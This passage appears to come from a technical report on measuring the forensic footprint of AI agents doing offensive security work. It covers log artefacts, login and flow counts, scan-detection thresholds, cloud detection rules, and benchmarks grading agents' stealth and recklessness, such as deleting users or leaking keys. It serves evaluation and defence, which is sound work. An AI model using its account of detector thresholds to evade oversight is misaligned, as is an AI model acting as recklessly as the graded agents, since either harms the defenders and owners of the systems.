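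- The System Resource Usage Monitor keeps running totals of applications' resource and network use.

The best persistent record of file changes is the change journal of NTFS, the standard Windows file system. Velociraptor's *The Windows USN Journal* (2020) explains that its records give a file's name and folder, the time, and the kind of change, such as creation or deletion. After agent B has deleted its 40 copies, the journal can therefore still prove that they existed, but it does not contain their contents or identify the process responsible. A single action, such as creating and saving a text file in Notepad, can add several records, so the number of records is not the number of changes.

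Estimates of how far back the journal reaches vary widely. Velociraptor sometimes finds a week or two on lightly used machines, and Fortuna (2025), in *NTFS artefacts for investigators*, gives about 20 days for active disks. psmths' *USN Journal* warns that it may be only days or even hours. All of these can be right, because a busier disk fills the journal's limited space sooner. If a record takes about 100 bytes, the usual 32 MB holds roughly 335,000 of them:

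335,000 records ÷ 12 per minute ≈ 19 days

335,000 records ÷ 1,000 per minute ≈ 5.6 hours.

Servers often have much larger journals, of 512 MB or more, according to Digital Investigator's *NTFS Forensics* (2026). At 1,000 records a minute, a 512 MB journal would hold nearly four days of history. Older copies of the journal may also survive in volume shadow copies, Windows' stored snapshots of a disk. An agent that creates and deletes many files shortens the history for everything on the same disk, so its later activity may displace records from the start of a long operation.

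### The machine that runs the harness

All the traces described so far are on the victim's machine. The harness usually runs on another machine, which holds different evidence: the software that drives the agent, its connections to the model and perhaps the prompts. The victim's logs would show agent B's script and upload, but not the instruction that led to them. Evaluators should count the traces on each machine separately, because the victim's defenders normally can't examine the attacker's computer. But if an agent installs its harness on the victim's machine, both kinds of trace end up on the same disk.

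Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) examined such a machine in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*. AutoGen is software that lets several agents exchange messages to complete a task. The researchers ran it on Windows 10 with an OpenAI model and gave it three tasks: writing code that counts prime numbers, writing a car-insurance marketing email, and giving examples of code that might crash a program. The first was meant as an ordinary request. The other two stood in for a phishing email and virus code, worded to look harmless to the model. The researchers stopped each run after three messages and immediately took a snapshot of the disk and memory.

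The disk showed that AutoGen was installed, and when. The network capture showed connections to the model's provider, but encryption hid the messages. Memory sometimes contained the model's replies, but its contents varied between tasks, even though the researchers captured it under nearly ideal conditions. An investigator might recover the user's first prompt from memory or from the script that started the run. The researchers had difficulty proving that a given output came from that machine, and they couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written a prompt. The AutoGen version they tested had no logging function. They expected later versions to restore it, so their results may not apply to newer harnesses.

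More of the conversation can survive when the model runs on the attacker's computer. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three programs that run models locally, on both Windows and Linux. Murtuza entered ten prompts in each program, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk.

| Program | Prompts recovered from disk | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | 100%, from chat files | 100%, with timestamps |
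| Ollama | 100% of those typed at its command line | None in the prompt history |
| llama.cpp | All those included in the launch command, from the shell's history; none typed in interactive mode | Not in the shell's history |

These recovery rates are probably too high for an agent. A harness normally sends prompts through a programming interface (API), and Ollama's prompt history omits API requests. Ollama's server log can show when those requests arrived, but may contain their text only if someone has turned on detailed logging. Murtuza says LM Studio has a separate store that includes API requests, but the recovery test searched only LM Studio's chat files.

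Shell history has a similar weakness. It is useful when a person types commands at a prompt, but a harness that opens a new non-interactive shell for each command normally adds nothing to it. The files that Murtuza recovered stay on disk until someone deletes them, but prompts held only in memory disappear when the program closes or the machine shuts down. To include those prompts in the harness machine's footprint, evaluators need to copy its memory while the agent is running.

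## Measuring logins, network flows and scan breadth

Process, file and registry counts describe one machine at a time. An agent that moves through a network also leaves login records on the machines it enters and flow records on the routers between them, and neither kind of record depends on Sysmon.

### One login, several records

Windows records a single login as several events. Most company networks use Kerberos, a system in which the domain controller checks the password and issues tickets. The account first requests a general ticket, and the domain controller logs event 4768. It then requests a ticket for one service, such as the file server, and the domain controller logs 4769. The file server then opens a session and logs 4624, so one login leaves three events. A second login to another server may add only two, because the account still holds its general ticket. Evaluators should therefore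 count sessions from 4624 and use the domain controller's events for machines whose logs are missing.

Failed logins are harder to count, because not all of them produce event 4625. Under Kerberos, the domain controller can refuse a wrong password before the file server is involved. The controller then logs event 4771, which appears only on domain controllers, according to Microsoft's *4771(F): Kerberos pre-authentication failed*. An evaluator who searched only the file server for 4625 might find no failures even if the intruder had spent an hour guessing passwords.

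The events a domain controller logs also depend on its audit settings. *Audit Kerberos Authentication Service*, from Elastic, which sells log-search software, gives the audit policy behind events 4768 and 4771. Event 4769 has a separate policy, which some companies may leave off, since Microsoft's *Audit Kerberos Service Ticket Operations* rates its event volume on domain controllers as very high.

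On Linux, the login file records the time, account, source address and result of each login over SSH, the usual way to log in remotely. One connection can carry several password guesses, so failed SSH logins can outnumber network flows.

An intruder in a cloud service may never log in to a machine. It can instead send API requests with a stolen access key, and the provider logs them. A record in CloudTrail, the main activity log of Amazon's cloud service AWS, gives the identity used, the call, the time, the source address and the program that sent the request. A count of an intruder's actions can depend on which cloud log it uses. In one scenario from an AWS incident response guide, an intruder lists a company's stored files, leaves no CloudTrail records for 14 minutes, and then deletes three files within 13 seconds. The storage service's own access log shows that the intruder copied two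 of those files during the gap, so a count of CloudTrail records alone would have missed the theft.

Three counts from these records are particularly useful:

- failed logins from each source machine in a stated time
- accounts per source, meaning how many different accounts one machine uses
- new pairs, meaning combinations of an account and a destination machine that never appeared in the baseline

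An agent that guesses one account's password wrongly 300 times adds 300 failed logins but only one account to the counts. If it tries a single password on each of 40 accounts and fails each time, it adds 40 failed logins and 40 accounts. An agent with a working stolen password may cause no failed logins, but it adds a new account-machine pair as soon as it logs in to a machine that the account's owner never uses.

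### 702 logins among 370 million

Much of the research on login counts uses data that Alexander Kent published in 2015 from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The dataset, *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events*, covers 58 consecutive days on the laboratory's internal network and contains 1,648,275,307 events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. About 1.05 billion of them are authentication events, according to *Lateral Movement Detection Using User Behavioral Analysis* (2022). That is roughly 1,460 per user per day, so most of them can't be people typing passwords. In all three sample lines the laboratory prints from the login file, a computer is starting a service or a batch job on itself.

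During those 58 days, a red team, which attacks a network with its owner's permission, broke into some of the computers. A separate file lists the logins the team made with compromised accounts. In three sample lines from that file, the team used three different accounts to log in from computer C17693 to three other computers within 36 minutes, which shows why the number of accounts per source is worth counting.

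*On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* tests detectors on everything after the first 41 hours. That period contains 369,569,626 remote login events, of which 702, or about one in 526,000, carry the red-team label. Nearly all of the 702 came from C17693. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the ordinary logins would raise about 370,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 702 red-team logins, only about one alert in 530 would be real.

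The paper re-tested three published detectors that score each login by how unusual it is for the two machines to connect. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen red-team login above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Average precision is the share of flagged logins that are malicious, averaged over the possible alert thresholds.

| Detector | AUC, as published | AUC, re-tested | Average precision, as published | Average precision, re-tested |
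|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 94% | 78.28% | Not given | 0.00% |
| Euler | 99.12% | 97.97% | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 99.83% | 98.44% | 32.27% | 0.09% |

Argus's AUC barely changed, while its average precision fell from about one in three to less than one in a thousand. The original tests had left out many ordinary logins, each of which could have caused a false alarm. Euler and Argus, for example, kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows protocol that the red team happened to use. When malicious logins are this rare, a high AUC is almost no guide to how many false alarms an analyst would have to read.

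The Los Alamos data has several limitations for testing footprint counts. The red team started on the second day, so the clean period before it is very short, and a weekly job that first ran on day five would look like a new pair. The laboratory included failed logins only for users who logged in successfully at least once, so guesses at accounts that don't exist are missing. *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, a description of the data by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, adds that the data may contain other signs of compromise that nobody has validated. All the labelled logins belong to one intrusion, so the share of them that a detector finds doesn't measure the share of intrusions it would catch, and a single hit may be enough to start an investigation that uncovers the rest.

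The laboratory later released a second collection, which Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017) describe in *Unified Host and Network Data Set*. It covers about 90 days and uses the same anonymised identities in its host and network records, so researchers can match the two.

### Hopper and the problem of harmless new pairs

Ordinary companies produce new pairs all the time, so a new pair isn't necessarily suspicious. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 784,459,506 successful logins at the storage company Dropbox over 15 months, from 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. They first removed print jobs, side effects of Kerberos and other "logins" that give nobody real access to a machine, which left about 19.5 million. They then removed about 30 automated connections that accounted for over 16 million of those, which left 3,527,844 logins, or 0.45% of the original number.

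Even in this cleaned data, an alert for every connection with no recent history would have fired more than 24,000 times, or over 1,600 times a month. The causes included on-call staff repairing machines they rarely access and employees just back from a long holiday.

Hopper, the detector that Ho and colleagues built, looks for a switch to somebody else's credentials combined with a destination that the original user hasn't accessed before. Suppose an intruder on Alice's laptop logs in to a shared server as Alice, steals Bob's password there and continues to a third machine as Bob. If Bob uses that machine every day, the last login isn't a new pairing of user and machine. Hopper links connected logins made within 24 hours of each other, traces the path back to Alice's laptop and raises an alert if Alice has no recent history on the third machine. When several people have used the shared server,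 the logs may not show who made the next login. Hopper then ranks the possible paths by rarity and alerts on the rarest, with a budget of five alerts a day in the main test.

Dropbox's logs contained one attack by a professional red team, and the researchers inserted 326 simulated ones. Hopper found 309 of the 327 (94.5%), including the red team's, and raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. SAL, which the researchers considered among the best earlier detectors, alerts on rare logins that match no normal pattern. It found 156 attacks with about as many false alarms as Hopper, and raised 27,927 false alarms when set to find 309. Ho and colleagues also cite an older classifier by Kent and others that looked for accounts using an unusual set of machines. It had a detection rate of 28% and wrongly flagged one user in 800, which would be about 16 people on a network with as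 many users as Los Alamos.

In 82 of the simulated attacks, the intruder used only connections that legitimate users had made before. A count of new pairs would be at or near zero for these attacks, yet Hopper detected 75 of the 82. It missed 18 attacks overall, nine of them because it had wrong information about the machines, such as an outdated owner.

It's unclear how well these figures would apply to AI agents, since none of the attackers was one. Hopper can also only detect movement that produces a login, and an agent that enters a machine through a software flaw may not produce any. Dropbox limits each employee's access fairly strictly. At a company where most accounts can reach everything, an intruder has less need to switch accounts, so Hopper would have less to detect.

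Later detectors have often kept the idea of looking at logins in groups. Larroche (2025), in *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, explains that intruders tend to explore from one compromised host, so their rare connections cluster around it, while harmless oddities are scattered across the network. Larroche's detector uses a general-purpose graph model with no training on security data. It outperformed Argus on two benchmarks, but Argus then did so badly in the 2026 re-test that this result means less than it once seemed to. The clustering is a good reason to report new pairs separately for each source machine when measuring footprints, since five new pairs from one laptop are more worrying than one from each of five laptops.

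### Flows, bytes and fan-out

An agent usually has to find machines before it can log in to them, and flow records capture that search. The flow count is the number of flow records that the agent's traffic adds. Bytes are the total data in those flows, preferably counted separately for sent and received data. Fan-out is the number of distinct hosts that one source contacts within a stated time. Scan breadth counts both addresses and ports, so an agent that tries 1,000 ports on a single host has a fan-out of one and a scan breadth of one address and 1,000 ports.

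These invented activities show how little the measures have in common. The process starts include only those on the agent's own machine, and the scan's byte count is based on one 48-byte packet per attempt.

| Activity | Process starts | Flows | Bytes | Fan-out | Address and port pairs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of 254 hosts on 1,000 ports | 1 | Up to 254,000 | About 12 MB | 254 | 254,000 |
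| SSH logins to 20 servers | 20 | 20 | Under 1 MB | 20 | 20 |
| Upload of one 10 GB archive | 1 | 1 | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |

The scan can show up as a single process start because one program makes all the attempts. Adding its host and network events would give 254,001, nearly all of it from the flow count. The upload would score only 2, although it is probably what the company cares about most. Evaluators should report host and network counts side by side instead of adding them.

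The scan may also leave far fewer than 254,000 flows, because scanning tools often skip the remaining ports on an address that doesn't answer. Sensors at routers may miss the scan entirely. A common size of local network has 254 usable addresses, and if the agent's machine is on the network it scans, its traffic may never cross a router. Los Alamos collected its flows at several key routers, so its data would not include that traffic.

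Duplicates, by contrast, inflate counts. In OpTC, the DARPA dataset, a connection between two hosts with system logs appears twice, once at each end. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* points out that each host also has six addresses. Counting addresses as hosts could therefore overstate fan-out by a factor of up to six.

A normal fan-out for one machine may be high for another. At Dropbox, over 90% of machines logged in to no more than ten others. Those that logged in to more than 100 belonged to system administrators or did internal scanning and monitoring. A fan-out of 50 would be odd for a receptionist's laptop but normal for a monitoring server, so a single limit for the whole network would either miss the laptop or flag the server.

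### The sequential scan test

In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) studied connections from the internet into two research laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) and the smaller ICSI. They found that the share of unreachable machines among those each source tried separated scanners from everyone else, which the number of unreachable machines did not. The share also depends much less on volume. Most unclassified sources had reached either all of the machines they tried or none of them. This makes sense because legitimate users generally know which server they want, whereas a scanner has to guess.

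Their test examines the first connection from a source to each new destination. It assumes that a benign source succeeds with probability 0.8 and a scanner with probability 0.2, and that attempts are independent. After each attempt, it updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if the source is benign. The ratio starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by a fixed factor:

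failure: (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

success: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4

After *f* failures and *s* successes, the ratio is therefore 4^(*f* − *s*).

The error rates that the user will accept determine the thresholds. For a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, and the lower one is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101. The upper threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a benign source to produce any given series of results that takes the ratio to 99. Summed over all such series, the chance of flagging a scanner is at least 99 times the chance of flagging a benign source. Since the chance of flagging a scanner can't exceed 1, the chance of flagging a benign source can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%.

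Three straight failures give a ratio of 4³ = 64, which is below the threshold. A fourth gives 4⁴ = 256, and the test flags the source. Four straight successes give 1/256, or about 0.004, and the test clears the source. The test ends when one outcome outnumbers the other by four.

A success in between cancels one failure. Suppose a source fails twice, succeeds once and then keeps failing:

| Attempt | Result | Ratio |
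|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 4 |
| 2 | Failure | 16 |
| 3 | Success | 4 |
| 4 | Failure | 16 |
| 5 | Failure | 64 |
| 6 | Failure | 256 |

The single success delays the alarm from the fourth attempt to the sixth. If successes and failures alternated exactly, the ratio would never reach either threshold.

The same arithmetic shows why the failure share matters more than volume. If a share *p* of *n* attempts fails, then

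*f* − *s* = *np* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *n*(2*p* − 1).

A source that fails on 90% of its attempts has four more failures than successes after about five attempts. At 60%, this takes about 20 attempts. Below 50%, extra attempts tend to make the source look more benign. A monitoring server that fails to reach 50 of the 1,000 machines it contacts will normally be cleared within its first few attempts, while a source that tries only four empty addresses gets flagged.

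Jung and colleagues estimate that the test needs 5.4 attempts on average to flag a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time. Their approximation ignores the jumps in the test's likelihood ratio. Requiring four more failures than successes raises the average to about 6.6. In practice the average was only 4.1, because real scanners failed almost every time. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, the estimate would rise to 11.8. Random scans could succeed that often on a crowded network. Machines occupied about 42% of ICSI's addresses, compared with 4.4% of LBL's. Evaluators should therefore publish how full their range's address space is, since the same random scan will fail less often and be harder to detect on a fuller one.

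The researchers compared their test with two intrusion detectors that used fixed thresholds. Bro, as both laboratories had configured it, flagged a source that contacted 20 destinations, counting only failed connections for some common services. Snort flagged a source that contacted five destinations within 60 seconds.

| Laboratory and method | Flagged sources that were scanners | Scanners flagged | Average destinations before the flag |
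|---|---|---|---|
| LBL, sequential test | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| LBL, Bro | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| LBL, Snort | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |
| ICSI, sequential test | 100% | 99.2% | 4.1 |
| ICSI, Bro | 100% | 2.9% | 36.9 |
| ICSI, Snort | 100% | 2.9% | 6.0 |

This comparison makes the sequential test look better than it is. The researchers labeled most of the "scanners" as such only because they failed with at least 80% of their destinations, and the test also measures failures. The researchers acknowledge that the argument is nearly circular. A fairer comparison uses only the scanners that Bro had flagged on its own. The test caught all of them, after about four destinations instead of 20 or more. It also wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign sources at LBL, but 29 of these were web crawlers and proxies, and crawling is arguably a form of scanning.

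The test misses much of an agent's footprint. It counts only the first connection to each destination, so an agent that repeats an identical scan, as the one in Acosta and colleagues' penetration test did, adds flows without changing the ratio. Scanning a thousand ports on one host also counts only once. The probabilities came from outsiders probing two laboratories more than 20 years ago. An agent already inside a company may be able to look up the names of real servers, and would then fail less often. It makes sense to report the failure share alongside scan breadth, because neither can replace the other.

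Later papers adapted the method. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined it with limits on how fast a host can make new connections. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applied sequential testing to the rate at which a host contacts new destinations. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot) addressed networks where machines and services come and go, which makes a failed connection weaker evidence of guessing.

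### A rate threshold for cloud calls

The share of attempts that fail is less useful in a cloud account, because a stolen key with broad permissions lets most requests succeed. Detection rules can instead count how many kinds of request an identity makes in a short time.

Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* is one such rule, which companies can run on their CloudTrail records. It selects requests sent with AWS's command-line tool whose names begin with Describe, List, Get or Generate, since these mostly just read information. It groups them by identity and by ten-second block, counts the distinct names in each group, and raises an alert if there are more than five. An agent that makes six different requests in one block therefore triggers the alert, while one that only lists the storage folders 1,000 times has a count of one and does not.

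Elastic rates the rule's severity as low and gives it a risk score of 21 out of 100. It lists three harmless sources of the same pattern:

- inventory and compliance scripts
- monitoring and deployment systems
- security scanners that look for a company's own assets

In its update of 3 November 2026, Elastic kept the same threshold and labelled the rule's noise as medium. Elastic's related rule, *AWS EC2 Multi-Region DescribeInstances API Calls*, covers one type of request sent to many regions. It has the same severity and score, and Elastic again lists scheduled scripts among the false positives.

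The low rating seems right, since the rule can also miss a serious theft. In the AWS scenario with the copied and deleted files, the intruder made only two listing requests, three seconds apart, before taking the data. Copies and deletions don't count as discovery calls, so the total would have stayed well below six.

Evaluators can still use the rule's count as one measure of how broadly an agent explores a cloud account, but they need to allow for chance. Because the ten-second blocks are fixed, six quick requests can fall into one block in one run, raising an alert, and be split across two in the next, raising none. Counting distinct requests over the whole run avoids this problem. Evaluators also need this count for the idle runs, because a compliance script may make the same six requests every hour.

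## Comparing footprints between runs

An agent that gets stuck early leaves few records, so a raw total can make a failed attack look like a careful one. Suppose agent A adds 4,000 events to the logs and completes ten steps of an attack, while agent B adds 1,500 events and completes two. B has the smaller total, but it added 750 events per completed step (1,500 ÷ 2), compared with 400 for A (4,000 ÷ 10).

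### Choosing a denominator

Suppose also that A touched eight hosts in four hours, and B touched two hosts in five hours.

| Events per | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 4,000 | 1,500 | How many records does one attempt add? |
| Step reached | 400 | 750 | How many records does progress cost? |
| Host | 500 | 750 | How much is there to find on a typical machine? |
| Hour | 1,000 | 300 | How far does the agent raise the normal rate of events? |

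The hourly figure matters because many alert rules count events within a time window. But it falls whenever the agent is idle, even though all the records remain. The per-host figure doesn't show whether events are concentrated on a few hosts. A's average would still be 500 if one server held 3,650 events and the other seven held 50 each.

Events per step is the fairest of the four measures when agents get different distances, but it treats all steps as equally noisy. Early steps often involve scanning, and an agent that gets further averages those events over more steps. Suppose A had added 1,800 events by the time it completed step two, while B had added 900 and then added 600 more failing at step three. B was quieter over the two steps that both agents completed. Evaluators can show this by counting events up to a milestone that both agents reached. They should report events from unfinished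 steps separately, since a defender can notice a failed attempt too. Liu and colleagues saw agents waste many steps on hosts that had no exploitable weakness.

Events per step is undefined for a run that completes no steps. Dropping such runs would remove some of the noisiest failures, so it's better to add up the events from all runs and divide by the total number of completed steps.

### Weighting by rarity

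All of these figures count a routine process start and a newly installed service as one event each. Evaluators can instead weight each event type by how unusual it is in the baseline:

weight in bits = −log₂(share of baseline host-days on which the type appears)

A host-day is one machine observed for one day. A type seen on every host-day gets 0 bits, one seen on half of them gets 1 bit, and one seen on 1 in 1,024 gets 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. Since these shares are fractions of host-days, each type should count once per host per day, however often the agent repeats it.

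Weighting event types by rarity can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose run A's 4,000 events all fall on one host-day and belong to three types, each of which appears on half of all host-days. Each type adds 1 bit, so A scores 3 bits. Run B could score 10 bits from one new service.

There is some evidence that rarity helps separate attacks from ordinary activity. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) ranked alerts by five signs: severity, rarity, the number of nearby alerts, the variety of rules that fired, and irregular timing. Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.87 for the best single sign. This supports using rarity alongside other signs more than using it alone. The study also covers only alerts, which are already a selection of suspicious events.

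Some rarity scores fall as the same type of alert recurs within a time window, so an attack that sets off one rule thousands of times makes its own alerts look common. *Kairos* (2023), an intrusion detector, avoids this by computing rarity from benign activity only. Footprint studies can do the same by computing rarity from their idle runs.

The weights depend heavily on those idle runs. A type that never appeared in the baseline has a share of zero, so its weight would be infinite. One remedy is to treat it as if it had appeared once, but then the baseline's size sets the maximum weight, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 host-days and 13.3 bits for 10,000. The same unfamiliar program would score twice as much in a laboratory with the larger baseline as in one with the smaller.

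How rare a command appears also depends on which machines are counted. *Carbon Filter* (2024), a system for ranking alerts, counts how often a command line occurred in the past seven days on the device, within the organisation and across all organisations. A remote administration command may be new to a receptionist's laptop but routine for the company. The system converts each count *f* into a score of 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + *f*)), so an unseen command gets 1 instead of infinity.

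Evaluators also have to choose how to define an event type. If the type includes the full command line, random file names make ordinary events look rare, just as they inflate the count of distinct command lines. *Exploration of Enterprise Server Data to Assess Ease of Modeling System Behavior* (2022) points out that rarity is useful only if a system in normal use produces few rare events. Evaluators can check this by scoring idle runs left out of the baseline. If these runs also score dozens of bits, the definition is too narrow.

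Adding the bits together can also overstate how rare related events are, because they aren't independent. Installing a service might produce a new file, a registry change and a process start, each seen on 1 in 1,024 host-days. Their bits add up to 30, which corresponds to about one host-day in a billion, but if the three records always appear together, the correct figure is 10 bits. Evaluators can group records that have a common cause before adding. Long operations also accumulate more bits because they produce more events. *After the Breach* (2024), a survey of incident response, describes how the investigation tool NoDoze applies a decay factor so that the length of a chain of events doesn't distort its score.

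### Medians and ranges

The same agent can attack the same network in different ways. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 attacked a message server with Metasploit, a standard toolkit, and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the host. Its results on the post-exploitation tasks also varied between attempts. It solved 31.7% of them in an average attempt, but 43.9% in at least one of three attempts.

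Footprints probably vary even more, because a single broad scan can add more events than everything else combined. Suppose five runs add 1,200, 1,300, 1,500, 1,700 and 24,000 events. The mean is 5,940, which is not close to any of the five counts. The median is 1,500. Reporting the range of 1,200 to 24,000 with it shows the run with the most events, which may be the one a defender would catch.

A range also roughly shows how well the runs estimate the typical footprint. Each independent run has an even chance of falling above or below the agent's true median, so all *n* runs fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The range of five runs therefore contains the true median about 94% of the time, but the range of three runs contains it only 75% of the time, so three runs per agent are too few for close comparisons.

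Evaluators should report footprints for successful runs, failed runs, and all runs combined. A median over successful runs alone favours an agent that succeeds only when the attack is easy.

### A person or a script for comparison

It's hard to judge whether 1,800 events by step two is a lot without knowing what the task requires. The count can be compared with that of a reference operator, another person or program that performs the same attack on the same range. If the median human tester adds 600 events by step two, the agent's footprint is three times as large.

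A fixed script is the cheapest reference and the easiest to repeat. SOCBED, the test network in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021), can generate a chain of attack steps from a seed, so the same seed gives the same chain. Running the same script before each batch of agent runs also checks the test range. If the script's trace count jumps, the sensors or the background activity have changed.

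Scripts leave traces of their own, though. In *AttackMate*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) compared their attack-scripting tool with Caldera, a widely used one that runs commands through a program planted on the target. In one scenario, each tool recorded network traffic, which normally adds one system log entry when the recording starts and another when it ends. Caldera left only the first because it couldn't interrupt the recording. Adding a time limit produced the second entry, but also an extra process that a person wouldn't normally have started. The researchers also cite an earlier comparison by Elgh and others, in which such tools produced significantly more events, and more types of event, than people carrying out the same attacks by hand. An agent could therefore leave fewer traces than a script like that and still leave more than a person.

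Human testers are a more realistic reference, but they are expensive and vary a lot. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people by experience into 20 pairs. In each pair, only one person could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network, and the researchers also ran the AI agent alone under the same budget. They measured security findings and out-of-scope actions, but the design would suit a footprint study.

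The result also shows why milestones matter, because the unaided agent never gained a foothold on an internal host. A comparison of total events on those hosts could have made it look stealthier than the people who got in. Counting actions wouldn't fix this, because the researchers counted a scan of a whole unauthorised subnet as one action, however many ports it covered, even though such a scan can add hundreds of thousands of flows.

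In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals and agents ran penetration tests on a large university's live network. The sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The IT staff knew about the exercise and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. Participants had little reason to avoid detection. Evaluators should give people and agents the same instructions about stealth, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of different instructions.

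The best arrangement is probably to include a script in every batch and use at least five human testers per range. Running the script both directly and through the agent's harness would show how many events the harness adds, such as the extra shell it opens for each command.

### StealthBench's formulas and results

Reading the agent's transcript is much cheaper than collecting telemetry. StealthBench, released in July 2026, is the most developed attempt to measure stealth this way. Dawson and Wood started from 11 incidents in which security-testing agents had behaved carelessly, and built 14 tasks around them. Each task is a small web application with a hidden string to recover, and has both a careful and a reckless solution. The tasks cover six dimensions:

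| Dimension | Example of a failure | Likely trace on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Credential handling | Putting a discovered key in an uploaded file | The upload, perhaps with the key |
| Destructive operations | Deleting existing users | A few deletion records and missing data |
| Detection cascade | Continuing at full speed after a block | Many requests and refusals |
| Telemetry injection | Sending a scanner's name with each request | The name, in ordinary request logs |
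| Artifact contamination | Leaving internal notes in a report | Often none |
| Noise discipline | Repeating a test that already worked | Extra requests |

Only detection cascade and noise discipline directly concern the number of records. The others are mostly about harm or about revealing who the attacker is.

Three judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, read each transcript along with a rubric for the task's dimension. Each returned a pass or fail and a score from 0 to 1. A run fails if at least two judges fail it, and its panel score is the average of the three. The benchmark then computes:

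safe success rate = runs solved and passed ÷ valid runs

reckless solve rate = runs solved and failed ÷ valid runs

Stealth@Solve = average panel score of the solved runs

Dawson and Wood planned 560 runs (8 models × 14 tasks × 5 attempts). Provider errors forced some repeats, and they kept the extra valid runs, for a total of 771. The last column below shows safe success recalculated from their results for each task, with all 14 tasks weighted equally.

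| Model | Valid runs | Solved | Safe success | Reckless | Stealth@Solve | Safe success, equal task weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 95 | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91 | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 103 | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 73 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 33 | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 40% |
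| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 41 | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 44 | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 | 34% |
| Trinity Large | 115 | 47 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 | 30% |

Weighting the tasks equally lowers the highest safe success rate from 54% to 45% and cuts Opus's lead over Nemotron from about 14 percentage points to five. The unequal run counts bias the original rates because the extra runs weren't spread evenly over the tasks. Opus had ten runs on each of the five tasks where it always succeeded safely, and only five on two of the tasks where it never did. Dawson and Wood argue that unequal run counts don't bias the rates because each model has its own denominator, but separate denominators don't correct for an uneven spread of runs across tasks.

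Stealth@Solve has another form of the early-failure problem. Every model solved the file-upload task safely every time, while agents solved the callback task in 70% of runs but never safely. So a model that solves mainly tasks like file upload will look disciplined. Trinity has the best score, but it solved the task in only 41% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had to run with its reasoning turned off, so its results also need caution.

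The judges agreed well. All three gave the same verdict on 677 of 770 transcripts (87.9%), and agreement between pairs ranged from 89.9% to 93.9%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.834. Dawson and Wood write that the judges agree on credential handling and diverge on noise discipline, but they publish agreement only by pair and overall, not by dimension. This gap is unfortunate because noise discipline is the dimension closest to what a footprint measures.

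An unreadable verdict counts as a failure with a score of 0. Of the 2,310 verdicts, 13 were unreadable, too few to change the results much. A bigger concern is that all three judges are also among the eight tested models, and no human experts checked their verdicts. Models with similar training could agree on a wrong verdict.

### PentestJudge's human check

An earlier system, *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025), did have human graders. It breaks a penetration test down into a tree of requirements that ends in yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent avoided a forbidden machine. The questions cover operational objectives, operational security (which includes stealth) and tradecraft. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. The judge model can search the transcript instead of reading it all at once.

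The researchers had a GPT-4.1 agent attack a practice network of five Windows machines. They graded three of its transcripts, which averaged 138 tool calls, and ran each judge five times on each transcript. They measured agreement with the human experts by F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall with 0.83, while random answers scored 0.49.

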